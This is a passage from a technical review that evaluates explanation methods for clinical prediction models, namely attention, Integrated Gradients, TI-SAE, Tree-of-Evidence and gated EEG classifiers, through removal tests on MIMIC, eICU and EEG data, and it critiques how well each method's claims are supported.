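| KernelSHAP | 5 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 5 of 6 | 8 of 9 |
| GIM | 6 of 6 | 8 of 9 |
| LIME | 5 of 6 | 9 of 9 |
| Random scores | 6 of 6 | 9 of 9 |

Gradient-weighted attention and Integrated Gradients both clearly do better than chance. The evidence is weaker for some alternatives, since random scores beat LIME and DeepLIFT on three of nine pairs each, and GIM on two. It is much less certain that gradient-weighted attention is better than Integrated Gradients. If the two were equally good, gradient-weighted attention would still win 4–2 or better about a third of the time.

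Speed is a stronger argument for gradient-weighted attention, which ran about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients. It needs gradients only at the real input, whereas Integrated Gradients needed them at 50 points between the reference input and the real one. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 mortality predictions would take 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 with LIME. Integrated Gradients was 36% faster than LIME, which suggests roughly 41 hours, and gradient-weighted attention would need about three.

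Fan and colleagues describe the length-of-stay transformer as the only exception to the success of gradient-weighted attention. They suggest that poor training was to blame, since the model's accuracy was 24%, against 58 to 59% for the other two models. Poor training doesn't fully account for the results, because gradient-weighted attention did worse than Integrated Gradients on two pairs, at least one of which involved a properly trained model. A faithful explanation should also describe a bad model correctly, since one of the main reasons to want an explanation is to find out why a model is bad.

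The ketoacidosis results also need care because the condition is so rare in this dataset that all three models were right more than 99.5% of the time while finding few of the cases. A random sample of 1,000 patients therefore probably contains only a handful with ketoacidosis, so the scores for this task mainly describe predictions that a patient does not have it.

Fan and colleagues suggest adding attention layers to recurrent models to make them easier to explain, and report no loss of accuracy. But StageAttn's AUROC was slightly lower than StageNet's, at 0.944 against 0.958 for mortality and 0.845 against 0.860 for ketoacidosis. A loss of this size may be acceptable.

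The benchmark doesn't contradict Yadav and Subbian, because it doesn't include raw attention. Gradient-weighted attention maps could also pass every removal test and still differ between models trained with different random seeds, as long as each map was faithful to its own model.

*Can Attention Be Used to Explain EHR-Based Mortality Prediction Tasks* (2023), an earlier study of patients with hemorrhagic stroke, tested attention scores directly and found that attention beat SHAP on removal scores. But the SHAP scores explained a different network from the attention model, whose predictions may simply have been easier to disturb. A fair comparison has to apply both methods to the same trained model.

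### Raw attention and Integrated Gradients on the same models

Yeo and colleagues make that comparison on four models. The table gives AOPC, the average fall in predicted probability as the test replaces the top-ranked measurements, each with the same patient's nearest observed value. The scores are averages over MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV and three prediction tasks: death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, and a stay of more than seven days.

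| Model | Raw attention | Integrated Gradients | TI-SAE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binned transformer | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.086 | 0.002 |
| Binned transformer, pretrained | 0.019 | 0.051 | 0.076 | 0.003 |
| HyMaTE | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.097 | 0.002 |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.067 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| BAT | – | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.006 |

HyMaTE combines a transformer with Mamba, a newer kind of sequence model, and BAT attends separately across times and across variables. Raw attention beats random scores on every model where Yeo and colleagues tested it, so the weights carry some information about what the models use. Raw attention matches Integrated Gradients on HyMaTE but gets less than a quarter of that method's score on STraTS.

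Attention can differ in how informative it is even between two versions of the binned transformer with the same architecture and the same AUROC of 0.861 for predicting deaths in MIMIC-III. One version first learned to forecast the next two hours of measurements, and its attention scored barely a third as high as the other's. A user could not tell from the AUROC that pretraining had made the attention map less informative.

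Sufficiency was even worse for the pretrained model. When it predicted deaths in MIMIC-III, keeping the 10% of measurements with the most attention and replacing the rest lowered the predicted probability by 0.250, while keeping a random 10% lowered it by only 0.051. A random 10% is spread across the patient's variables and hours, so nearby readings can substitute for much of what is missing. The 10% with the most attention evidently left out information essential to the prediction.

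Attention scores poorly on STraTS largely because the model averages each layer's output with its input instead of adding the two, which makes the hidden states for different measurements more alike. Yeo and colleagues switched to ordinary addition followed by normalisation and tested the new version on predicting deaths in MIMIC-III. Attention's AOPC rose from 0.010 to 0.046, while that of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.064 to 0.048, nearly closing the gap.

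The same change made attention maps less clinically plausible, which Yeo and colleagues measure by how well each map picks out readings that count as abnormal under SOFA, a standard score for organ failure. Attention's AUROC on this test fell from 0.611 to 0.542, while its removal score more than quadrupled. Anyone who chose between the two versions by how medically sensible their maps looked would have picked the one whose attention had less to do with its predictions.

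Attention beat Integrated Gradients on three of the four models when the test deleted measurements, but lost on all four when the test replaced them with medians. Yeo and colleagues also ran the binned transformer, trained to predict death in MIMIC-III, on MIMIC-IV patients admitted from 2014 onwards. Attention's AOPC fell only from 0.100 to 0.097, while that of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.086 to 0.045. Both groups of patients came from the same hospital, so this tests change over time but not transfer to another institution.

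None of these comparisons accounts for the variation that Yadav and Subbian found. The margins of error in Yeo and colleagues' tables, about 0.001 to 0.004, come from resampling patients, so they don't include variation from retraining the predictive models. The gap of 0.002 between attention and Integrated Gradients on HyMaTE is negligible in any case. The gap of 0.007 on the binned transformer might disappear if the models were retrained.

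Attention and other methods may disagree partly because some variables are measured more often than others. In *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*, SHAP favoured variables with a strong direct influence on the prediction, including laboratory results, while attention sometimes favoured densely sampled vital signs. If a patient has 48 heart rate readings and two lactate results, and a model gives every measurement the same weight, heart rate receives 96% of the total. Attention summed by variable can therefore reflect how often each variable was measured as much as how important it was to the prediction.

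Learned masks, another possible remedy, also get little support from the results on these models. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) argues that gradient, occlusion and permutation methods work poorly on intensive care data, and recommends learned masks that build in continuity over time. Dynamask is such a method, and its AOPC was between 0.012 and 0.034, below that of Integrated Gradients on all five models. Yeo and colleagues had to adapt Dynamask to irregular records, which may have lowered its scores. They also adapted TimeX and TimeX++, which then scored close to random, and left both out of the comparison because they doubted the adaptations had worked.

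### Recurring patterns instead of single cells

TI-SAE, the method with the best scores on four of the five models, is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds another model's hidden states from a small number of active components. The predictive model stays frozen. Its hidden states go into a grid with one vector $h_{t,v}$ for each hour $t$ and variable $v$, and TI-SAE learns a dictionary of 1,280 patterns that it can reuse across patients. The strength of pattern $k$ at hour $t$ is

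$$A_k(t) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_v o_{t,v}\, w_{k,v}\,(h_{t,v} \cdot d_k) + b_k\Big)$$

where $o_{t,v}$ is 1 if the measurement exists and 0 if not, $d_k$ is the direction in the hidden states that the pattern responds to, and $b_k$ is an offset. The weights $w_{k,v}$ are zero for all but five variables, and for all but three when TI-SAE rebuilds the hidden states. Each pattern also has up to four bell-shaped time windows, the "islands" in the method's full name:

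$$g_{k,j}(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{(t - \mu_{k,j})^2}{2\sigma_{k,j}^2}\right)$$

with a centre $\mu_{k,j}$ and a width $\sigma_{k,j}$ that depend on the patient. A separate selector then learns which 64 windows best account for the frozen model's prediction. For one patient who died, the explanation included a kidney pattern centred on hour 20, another on hour 33, and a coma pattern on hour 46. A doctor can read this more easily than several hundred coloured cells.

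The time windows and the penalty that keeps each pattern within one organ system make the patterns easier to read, but they do not account for the high scores. On deaths in MIMIC-III, the full method had an AOPC of 0.149, compared with 0.145 without the time windows and 0.184 without the penalty. A standard sparse autoencoder, with a modified selector that received extra information about the variables, reached 0.155. Limiting each pattern to a few variables mattered more, since AOPC fell to 0.061 without that limit. The selector alone, applied to the raw hidden states, scored only 0.038.

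A pattern can also include a variable that is missing from the patient's record. One pattern for stable circulation gives weight to NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, although none of the patients in the published examples had the test. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the model may have inferred something equivalent from other measurements, but note that nobody can verify this from the record.

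TI-SAE is fairly stable when researchers retrain it on the same predictive model. With new seeds for both the dictionary and the selector, 77% of matched patterns shared at least two of their three main variables, against 1.2% by chance. With the dictionary fixed and only the selector retrained, two selectors agreed on about 53 of a patient's top 64 patterns, based on an average overlap of 0.708 (shared patterns divided by all patterns in either set).

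This experiment differs from Yadav and Subbian's because the model being explained never changed. Yeo and colleagues come closer to theirs when they compare dictionaries from different predictive models. Matched patterns still used similar variables, with 78 to 88% sharing two of three, but the selectors ranked the patterns' importance differently. Their rankings agreed at 0.089 to 0.163, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.055 is chance, compared with 0.401 for retraining on one model. Similar patterns with different rankings would be expected if models trained on the same records learn to rely on different parts of them.

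A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labeled each pattern based on its main variables and example records from the patients in whom it was most active. Four hospital clinicians, each with at least ten years' experience, rated 30 of these labels from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and meaningful). Their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40. Agreement between them was only fair, and six labels received a 2 from at least one clinician, often for naming a specific cause, such as cardiogenic shock, that the variables couldn't establish. The ratings show that the labels mostly fit the data behind them, but they don't show that the predictive model treats a pattern as the named condition.

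Yeo and colleagues then had a language model write prose explanations from either TI-SAE's patterns or the cells another method ranked highest, and asked a second language model to pick the better of each pair. Over 50 patients, TI-SAE beat raw attention 30 to 17 on reasoning in clinical concepts, with 3 ties, and 28 to 22 on usefulness for care. It led 19 to 15 on faithfulness, with 16 ties, but that margin is too small to mean much, and a judge reading prose explanations can't observe what the predictive model did. The clinicians compared TI-SAE only with Integrated Gradients. They preferred TI-SAE on the first two criteria and were almost evenly split on faithfulness.

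Much of this preference came from the labels. When Yeo and colleagues removed them, the prose based on TI-SAE's patterns no longer clearly beat the prose based on single cells. A label such as "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria" combines information from other patients' records with the language model's own medical knowledge. It can help a doctor recognise a condition quickly, but it adds no evidence that the condition produced this patient's prediction.

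## Removal tests of evidence selectors in clinical models

TI-SAE and the attention methods explain clinical models that predict from a patient's whole record. Two systems from 2026 aim to link the prediction more closely to the evidence they show. Tree-of-Evidence, from Nnamdi and colleagues, searches for a small set of hours and report passages that is enough to reproduce an ICU model's prediction. tPoE-EIB, from Wang and colleagues, diagnoses patients from EEG recordings of brain activity, using a classifier that receives only gated evidence. Both teams ran removal tests, which support some of their claims much better than others.

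### How Tree-of-Evidence searches

The ICU model consists of two networks. One is recurrent and processes the 24 hourly windows. The other processes radiology reports, which Nnamdi and colleagues cut into passages of about three sentences. Each network outputs a logit, and the model adds the two:

$$p = \sigma(\ell_{\mathrm{hours}} + \ell_{\mathrm{reports}})$$

Both networks also receive findings from the patient's latest chest X-ray and electrocardiogram. The search holds these findings fixed, so they can affect every prediction but never appear in an explanation.

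The networks first learn to predict from all the evidence, and their parameters are then fixed. Two small selectors learn to score each hour and each passage, using the straight-through estimator. For a new patient, the selectors propose up to 24 hours and 20 passages, and a beam search builds an explanation from them. It starts with nothing selected, tries adding each candidate, keeps the eight best selections, and extends those in the same way for up to ten steps. A selection's score is the objective given earlier: the model's confidence in its original class, plus $\lambda$ times stability (one minus the fidelity error), minus $\mu$ for each selected hour or passage. By default $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 0.05$, and the search stops early if a selection meets thresholds of 0.9 for confidence and sufficiency.

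The prediction that a doctor would see still comes from the full record, so every hour can influence it. The search computes the selection afterwards as an explanation. During the search, though, the model does lose access to the blanked input, because the blanking happens before the recurrent network runs and the model handles each passage separately.

### One patient's search

For the paper's Patient B, the model predicted a 0.861 probability of death. The search's first eight steps all added hours, starting with hours 23 and 1, and brought the confidence to 0.840. The ninth step added a radiology passage describing fluid in the lungs, which lowered the confidence to 0.833. The tenth added another passage without changing the confidence, and the search ended because it had reached its limit.

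The score after eight steps was 0.840 + 0.979 − 0.40 = 1.419. After nine it was 0.833 + 0.972 − 0.45 = 1.355, so adding the passage made the explanation worse by the search's own measure. The search still added it because every step has to add something, and each step compares only selections of the same size. Nnamdi and colleagues note that the size penalty has no effect at a fixed size, so it never changes which selection is chosen.

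They describe the passage as clinical grounding for the high predicted risk, and the dip in confidence as noise. But a frozen network gives the same output every time, so the dip is a small but real effect. The drop from 0.840 to 0.833 takes the total logit from 1.66 to 1.61. Because the model adds its two logits and the hours were unchanged, the passage lowered the report network's output by about 0.05. A doctor would expect fluid in the lungs to raise the risk of death, so the passage makes the explanation more plausible, but it did not support the model's prediction.

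Another patient, Patient A, had a predicted risk of 0.0005. The search stopped after selecting a single hour, which gave 0.998 confidence in survival. Nnamdi and colleagues describe this hour as showing "acute instability", which would be strange evidence for a risk close to zero. The model might predict survival with nearly the same confidence when every hour is blank, and reporting that prediction would show how much the selected hour added.

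### Accuracy and fidelity

In the main test, the model predicts death in hospital for 11,179 MIMIC-IV stays. Its AUROC is 0.806 with the full record. The table shows its results when it receives only the units (hours or passages) that each method selects. "Error" is fidelity error, and "selector ranking" takes the units with the highest selector scores without a search.

| Method | AUROC, 1 unit | AUROC, 5 units | AUROC, 10 units | Error, 1 unit | Error, 5 units | Error, 10 units |
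|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-of-Evidence | 0.783 | 0.800 | 0.803 | 0.096 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| Selector ranking | 0.768 | 0.774 | – | 0.107 | 0.081 | – |
| SHAP | 0.764 | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.123 | 0.039 | 0.024 |
| LIME | 0.564 | 0.695 | 0.743 | 0.229 | 0.171 | 0.126 |

Nnamdi and colleagues emphasise that five units retain at least 98% of the full model's AUROC on every dataset. That percentage makes the result look stronger than it is, because guessing without any evidence already gives an AUROC of 0.5. By the same measure, LIME's single unit retains 70%, although its AUROC of 0.564 is barely better than guessing.

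The search clearly outperforms SHAP with one unit. The two are level with five units, and with ten SHAP comes considerably closer to the original probabilities. The scoring formula may explain this. At $\lambda = 1$, once a selection makes the model more confident than the full record did, any further confidence raises the first term and lowers the second by the same amount. For example, if the full record gives a patient a 31% risk of death, the model predicts survival with probability 0.69. Before the size penalty, a selection that reproduces the 31% risk scores 0.69 + 1.00 = 1.69, and one that gives a 1% risk scores 0.99 + 0.70 = 1.69, so the formula does not favor the accurate selection.

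Fidelity was also much worse outside MIMIC-IV. With five units, the error was between 0.031 and 0.042 on the four MIMIC-IV tasks but 0.124 on eICU, where the two predictions for a patient differed by about 12 percentage points on average. AUROC on eICU fell only from 0.822 to 0.808, since it hardly changes with a general shift in patients' predicted risks. The eICU figures come from a single training run.

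### What the search adds to a ranking

Without the stability term, Nnamdi and colleagues' search does no better than the selector ranking. With five units, both reach an AUROC of 0.774, and their fidelity errors are 0.080 and 0.081. The search therefore halves the error in the table only when its objective includes that same error.

The gain in AUROC has a similar problem. The search starts from the prediction on the full record and looks for units that reproduce it, which is a form of the class-dependent selection that Jethani and colleagues warn about. There are more than a million ways to choose five units from 44 candidates, and the search tries up to about 1,400 of them. Some of these will probably come close to the full-record prediction even if the model relied on other hours. The selector ranking doesn't use that prediction, so the rise from 0.774 to 0.800 could be due to better evidence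 or to the search's use of the prediction.

However, optimising a score does not have to produce bad explanations. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, used beam search to maximise comprehensiveness minus sufficiency for a model that classifies short film reviews. The search scored 0.720, against 0.649 for LIME. When they checked whether the search had merely exploited the metric, they found no strong evidence that its explanations worked by fooling the model. The explanations also did well on average on other removal scores and were competitive on tests with known answers.

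Tree-of-Evidence does worse than the selector ranking on comprehensiveness, a score it did not optimise, at 0.111 against 0.136. The standard deviations across training runs are about 0.015, so this gap alone is not decisive. But in both this comparison and another, the version that matches the original probability more closely selects evidence whose removal changes the prediction less. In the second comparison, Nnamdi and colleagues measured stability in logits instead of probabilities, and fidelity error rose from 0.030 to 0.054 while comprehensiveness rose from 0.097 to 0.131.

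Comprehensiveness may be low in Tree-of-Evidence because the selected units cancel out, as tends to happen when a selection fairly represents both sides of a case. The earlier patient had a 57% risk and four pieces of evidence worth 1.5, 1.0, −1.2 and −1.0 on the logit scale. Removing 1.5 and −1.2, the pair that best preserves the prediction, leaves a risk of 50%, so comprehensiveness is only 0.07. Removing the two positive pieces, which overshoot the prediction when shown alone, leaves 10%, so comprehensiveness is 0.47. Removing each selected unit separately would show whether the units in Tree-of-Evidence cancel out or the model depends little on them.

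### A network that has never seen blank hours

The ICU networks are trained only on complete evidence, so the search scores every selection by a network's output on records unlike any in its training data. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) measured how much this matters for text. They trained ordinary BERT classifiers, and others that were also given a copy of each training text with 50 to 95% of its words masked at random, then searched for the best explanations of both.

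Random search found high scores much more easily for the ordinary models. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the explanations it found averaged 56 points of comprehensiveness for these models and 32 for those trained on masked text. Hase and colleagues suggest that on unfamiliar inputs it is easier to find a set of words that sends the model's confidence to 0 or 1. The model's behaviour on such inputs also depends partly on its random starting parameters, which an explanation is not expected to reflect.

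Random search also beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, with about 1,000 model runs per explanation. The evaluation of Tree-of-Evidence therefore lacks an important control. Nnamdi and colleagues compare their method with a random selection, but a fairer baseline would be the highest-scoring of about 1,400 random selections for each patient.

Training on masked text cost Hase and colleagues 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on average, so the same remedy looks affordable for hospital records. A cheaper option leaves the network alone. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain-scan classifier that correctly detects a tumour but switches to "healthy" when they blank out irrelevant parts of the image. They treat this as a systematic lean towards one class, and correct it by adjusting the model's outputs $z$:

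$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

They fit $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected output on a partly blanked input matches the class the model predicted on the full input. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction of the input blanked.

For a model with a single logit, the correction is a slope and an offset. If the slope is positive, the correction changes patients' predicted probabilities but not their ranking. On eICU, Tree-of-Evidence preserved the ranking well but the probabilities badly, so such a correction might remove much of the 0.124 error. If it did, the error would mostly be due to the blanks. Sridhar and colleagues report better sufficiency for LIME and SHAP after the correction, but part of this improvement is expected because they fit the correction to restore the original prediction from incomplete inputs.

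### Evidence in favour of the search

Nnamdi and colleagues suggest that a prediction may be unreliable when the search reaches its step limit. Among eICU patients whom the model predicted would die, the search reached that limit for 7.3% of those who survived and 0.3% of those who died. On MIMIC-IV, the figures were 30.2% and 7.2%.

Exhausted searches could help identify false alarms. The model was wrong about 3,147 of the 11,179 MIMIC-IV test stays, and since only about 1,290 of those patients died, at least 1,850 of the errors were false alarms. If the exhaustion rates apply to the same patients, ignoring every alarm with an exhausted search would remove at least 550 false alarms and lose fewer than 100 correct ones.

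But the model's confidence, rather than the search, may be what separates correct alarms from false ones. Patient B's full record gave a probability of 0.861, so even a selection that reproduced it perfectly would have missed the threshold of 0.9. For any patient whose full record gives a probability below 0.9, a selection can meet the threshold only by giving a higher probability than the full record does. The model is usually more confident in correct alarms than in false ones, so correct alarms would exhaust the search less often whatever it selected. The search needs to be compared with a rule that ignores the same number of alarms by picking those with the lowest predicted risk, which requires no search.

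The same reasoning makes the eICU result look less reassuring. The search met its thresholds for 92.7% of the false alarms. Unless nearly all of those patients already had a predicted risk above 0.9, the model often predicted a higher risk of death from the selected hours than from the full record, even though these patients survived.

In another experiment, Nnamdi and colleagues retrained the model with an artificial yes-or-no feature that had an 80% correlation with death in the training data and none in the test data. The search then needed 4.5 times as much evidence and met its thresholds for 46% of patients, down from 93%. With the retrained model, it met them for 55% of patients who had the feature and 37% of those who didn't. The search therefore behaves differently when a model relies on a false clue. However, someone would already have to suspect the feature to split patients by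 it, and the reported results show how long the search took but not whether it selected the false clue.

In the most concrete example, a patient died although the ICU model had predicted a low risk. The patient's score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, where 15 means fully alert, stayed between 8 and 10. Oxygen saturation was near 100% in the hours that the search selected, and Nnamdi and colleagues conclude that the model relied on stable breathing and ignored the coma score. A language model that received the same case predicted a high risk and cited the coma score. Its reasoning was medically better, but it would have been a false explanation of the ICU model's prediction, because a faithful explanation should expose a model's bad reasoning.

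The evidence doesn't quite support the conclusion about the coma score. The search selects whole hours, each containing many measurements, so it can't show that the oxygen reading mattered and the coma score didn't. Replacing the coma score with a normal or a worse one and running the model again would show whether the score mattered.

### An EEG classifier behind gates

tPoE-EIB stands for "tempered product-of-experts evidence-information bottleneck". Wang and colleagues designed it as a replacement for the last part of an EEG model. A large pretrained network, which stays frozen, turns the recording into a grid with one vector for each electrode channel and time segment. tPoE-EIB averages the grid over channels to get one vector $H_s$ per segment, and over segments to get one vector $H_c$ per channel. Small networks give every segment and every channel a gate $g$ between 0 and 1, and two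 summaries result:

$$e_{\mathrm{time}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} g_s H_s, \qquad e_{\mathrm{chan}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} g_c H_c$$

Each summary goes to its own "expert", a small network that outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each of the same 64 hidden numbers. For each number, the model fuses the two opinions into

$$\mu = \frac{\alpha_t\, \mu_t/\sigma_t^2 + \alpha_c\, \mu_c/\sigma_c^2}{1 + \alpha_t/\sigma_t^2 + \alpha_c/\sigma_c^2}$$

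where $t$ marks the time expert and $c$ the channel expert. An expert with a smaller variance counts for more, and the 1 in the denominator pulls the result towards zero when both are unsure. The classifier receives only the 64 fused numbers.

The tempering factors $\alpha_t$ and $\alpha_c$ lie between 0 and 1. Both summaries come from the same grid, so fusing them at full strength would count some evidence twice. If both experts received the same noisy signal with a variance of 1, full-strength fusion would give a certainty (one over the variance) of 3 instead of the correct value of 2. Setting both factors to 0.5 would give the correct value, and in training they settled near 0.5.

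### Five audits

Wang and colleagues test the gates and the fusion with five interventions and measurements, which they call audits. The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) in per cent, with a plain linear classifier on the same frozen network for comparison. It also gives the results of two of the audits.

| Task | Linear | tPoE-EIB | Time gap | Channel gap | Points lost without time expert | Points lost without channel expert |
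|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal recordings | 79.0 | 80.7 | 0.161 | 0.061 | 22.6 | 30.1 |
| Event types | 46.7 | 48.8 | 0.150 | −0.003 | 14.5 | 22.4 |
| Seizures | 74.2 | 76.4 | 0.098 | −0.010 | 13.0 | 26.9 |
| Stages of cognitive decline | 28.5 | 38.5 | 0.340 | −0.172 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Depression | 54.2 | 58.8 | 0.148 | 0.104 | 16.9 | 15.3 |
| Cerebrovascular disease | 56.8 | 58.0 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 3.7 | 1.8 |

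The restriction does not lower accuracy relative to the linear classifier or to a version that passes both gated summaries straight to the classifier. But ContraWR, a self-supervised EEG model, reached 65.7% on depression and 64.2% on cerebrovascular disease, about six or seven points more than tPoE-EIB. Both are two-class tasks, where guessing gives 50%.

Wang and colleagues compute the gaps from insertion and deletion tests, ordering the segments or channels from the highest gate to the lowest. Each gap is the average probability of the target class during insertion minus the average during deletion. A random order should give a gap of about zero, and reversing an order reverses the sign of its gap.

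All six time gaps are positive, so the time gates rank segments better than chance. The channel gates have a negative gap on four tasks, although two of those gaps are practically zero. For cognitive decline, blanking the electrodes with the lowest gates first would have given a gap of +0.172. Accuracy does not reveal this kind of failure. On the depression task, removing any one of the three penalties that shape the gates changed the channel gap from 0.104 to between −0.113 and −0.190, while accuracy rose slightly.

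The gates don't outperform a post-hoc method on the same model either. Wang and colleagues report gaps for Integrated Gradients on tPoE-EIB that match or exceed the gates' gaps in 11 of 12 comparisons. On depression, the channel gap is 0.365 with Integrated Gradients and 0.104 with the gates. The Integrated Gradients figures are averages over three training runs, while the gate figures come from selected checkpoints, so small differences mean little. Still, there is no sign that building the explanation into the model made the explanation a better guide to which parts of the input matter.

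The second audit switches off one expert by setting its $\alpha$ to zero. For abnormal recordings, removing the channel expert lowers accuracy by 30.1 points, which would bring it to about 50%, no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues conclude from this that channels are the dominant source of evidence. But the classifier always received both experts' opinions during training, so the fused values from one expert are unlike those it was trained on. For depression, subtracting the losses from removing each expert leaves accuracies of about 42% and 44%. A model that had only lost useful evidence would fall to 50%, so if the audited model was about as accurate as the average, the intervention made its predictions systematically wrong.

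A third audit replaces all the gates on one axis with the same constant and measures accuracy as the constant changes. For cerebrovascular disease, the time gates had settled at 0.998 for nearly every segment, with a standard deviation of about 0.00008. Gates this uniform don't select among segments, yet their ranking has a time gap of 0.196. Lowering them to zero reduced accuracy by 7.3 points, and Wang and colleagues conclude that temporal evidence is only weakly causal for this task. However, the model's accuracy was only 58.0% to begin with, eight points above chance, so the drop removed nearly all of its advantage over chance.

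On depression, lowering the constant from 0.6 to 0.5 reduced accuracy by 44.1 points. Starting from an accuracy near 58.8%, that would leave about 15%, which again means reversed predictions. The classifier seems very sensitive to the scale of the gated features, but the drop doesn't show that the patients' recordings contained 44 points' worth of temporal evidence.

The remaining two audits only take measurements. "Posterior reliance" gives the share of total certainty that comes from each expert. For abnormal recordings, the time expert supplies 14%, the channel expert 24%, and the fixed pull towards zero 62%. These shares have the same weakness as attention weights, because each multiplies a mean that may be large or small. Multiplying the shares by the means would give the actual contributions.

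"Expert disagreement" measures how far apart the two experts' distributions are. For abnormal recordings, it was higher when the model was right than when it was wrong, so Wang and colleagues treat it as a sign of conflict between the two kinds of evidence rather than a measure of uncertainty.

### What a closed gate does not exclude

The formulas for the summaries show that the model can still use an electrode whose gate is near zero. The channel gates act only on the channel summary, while the time summary averages over all the electrodes regardless of their gates. With 16 channels, an electrode whose gate is fully closed still supplies one sixteenth of every segment's vector in the time summary. Likewise, a segment whose time gate is closed still contributes to the channel summary. The model excludes information from one electrode at one moment only if both gates are closed. As Wang and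 colleagues acknowledge, the design also cannot represent evidence that matters only at one electrode during one second, such as a spike.

The frozen network adds to the problem because it can move information between positions. In most of the experiments it is *CodeBrain* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which was built to combine local and distant parts of a recording. One component is a convolution that spans the whole sequence, and another lets nearby positions attend to each other. Pretraining hides parts of the recording and has the network predict codes for them from the rest, which trains it to move information between positions. The vector labelled "second 12, left occipital electrode" can therefore contain information from other seconds, so a high gate on it does not prove that anything happened at that electrode in that second.

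The insertion and deletion audit partly addresses this because it blanks parts of the raw recording and reruns the whole model. Its positive time gaps are evidence that segments with high gates tend to matter in the recording itself. There is no such evidence for channels on most tasks. Switching off experts or overriding gates tests only the features. A direct check would be to alter one electrode's signal for one second and measure how far the change spreads through CodeBrain's grid, much as Brunner and colleagues did for words in BERT.

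The gates may also encode the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues trained a version of the model to separate patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 77.4%. A logistic regression that received only the 58 channel gates, not the features they multiply, reached between 88.8% and 97.9%. Wang and colleagues present this as a sign that the gates capture relevant spatial patterns, but it also means that the gate network, which processes the full grid, has largely encoded the diagnosis before any evidence reaches the classifier.

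Part of that result could come from recognising individual patients, if the regression was trained on some of a patient's windows and scored on others. On the task with abnormal recordings, a similar probe identified the patient from the channel gates 30.9% of the time, compared with 0.4% by chance.

The classifier does not receive the gates directly, but their overall level changes the size of the summaries. Channel gates were about twice as high in abnormal recordings as in normal ones in every region of the scalp. The classifier could use that difference alone to separate the two classes, whatever the electrodes recorded. Rescaling each patient's gates to the same average and measuring accuracy again would show how much the model depends on this difference.

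### Inspecting the record or the decision

Tree-of-Evidence lets people inspect the input side of a prediction. Anyone with the frozen model can blank every hour outside the selection, run it again and confirm the number, but that number is a second prediction, made from a record with most of its hours missing. Patient B's 0.861 came from all 24 hours and all the reports, and the search doesn't show how the model combined them. The model's two logits could partly answer that without a search, since they show exactly how much came from the hours and how much from the reports, each with the background findings included.

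tPoE-EIB makes the last stage of the actual decision inspectable. The gates and experts are part of the calculation that produces the diagnosis, so a developer can switch one off and observe the effect on that calculation. This is useful for finding out whether a model depends more on when something happened or on where, provided that the classifier has also trained with one expert missing. It is much less useful to a neurologist who wants to know which stretch of the recording to look at, because the route from the recording to the gated features remains opaque.

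tPoE-EIB and Tree-of-Evidence could each use part of the other's design. If tPoE-EIB's gates set parts of the raw recording to exactly zero, closing a gate would keep its part of the recording out of the features. CodeBrain might handle the blanks fairly well, since its pretraining already hides parts of the recording. Tree-of-Evidence needs similar training, with random hours and passages missing, before its search can distinguish the evidence a prediction depends on from gaps that happen to reproduce the prediction.
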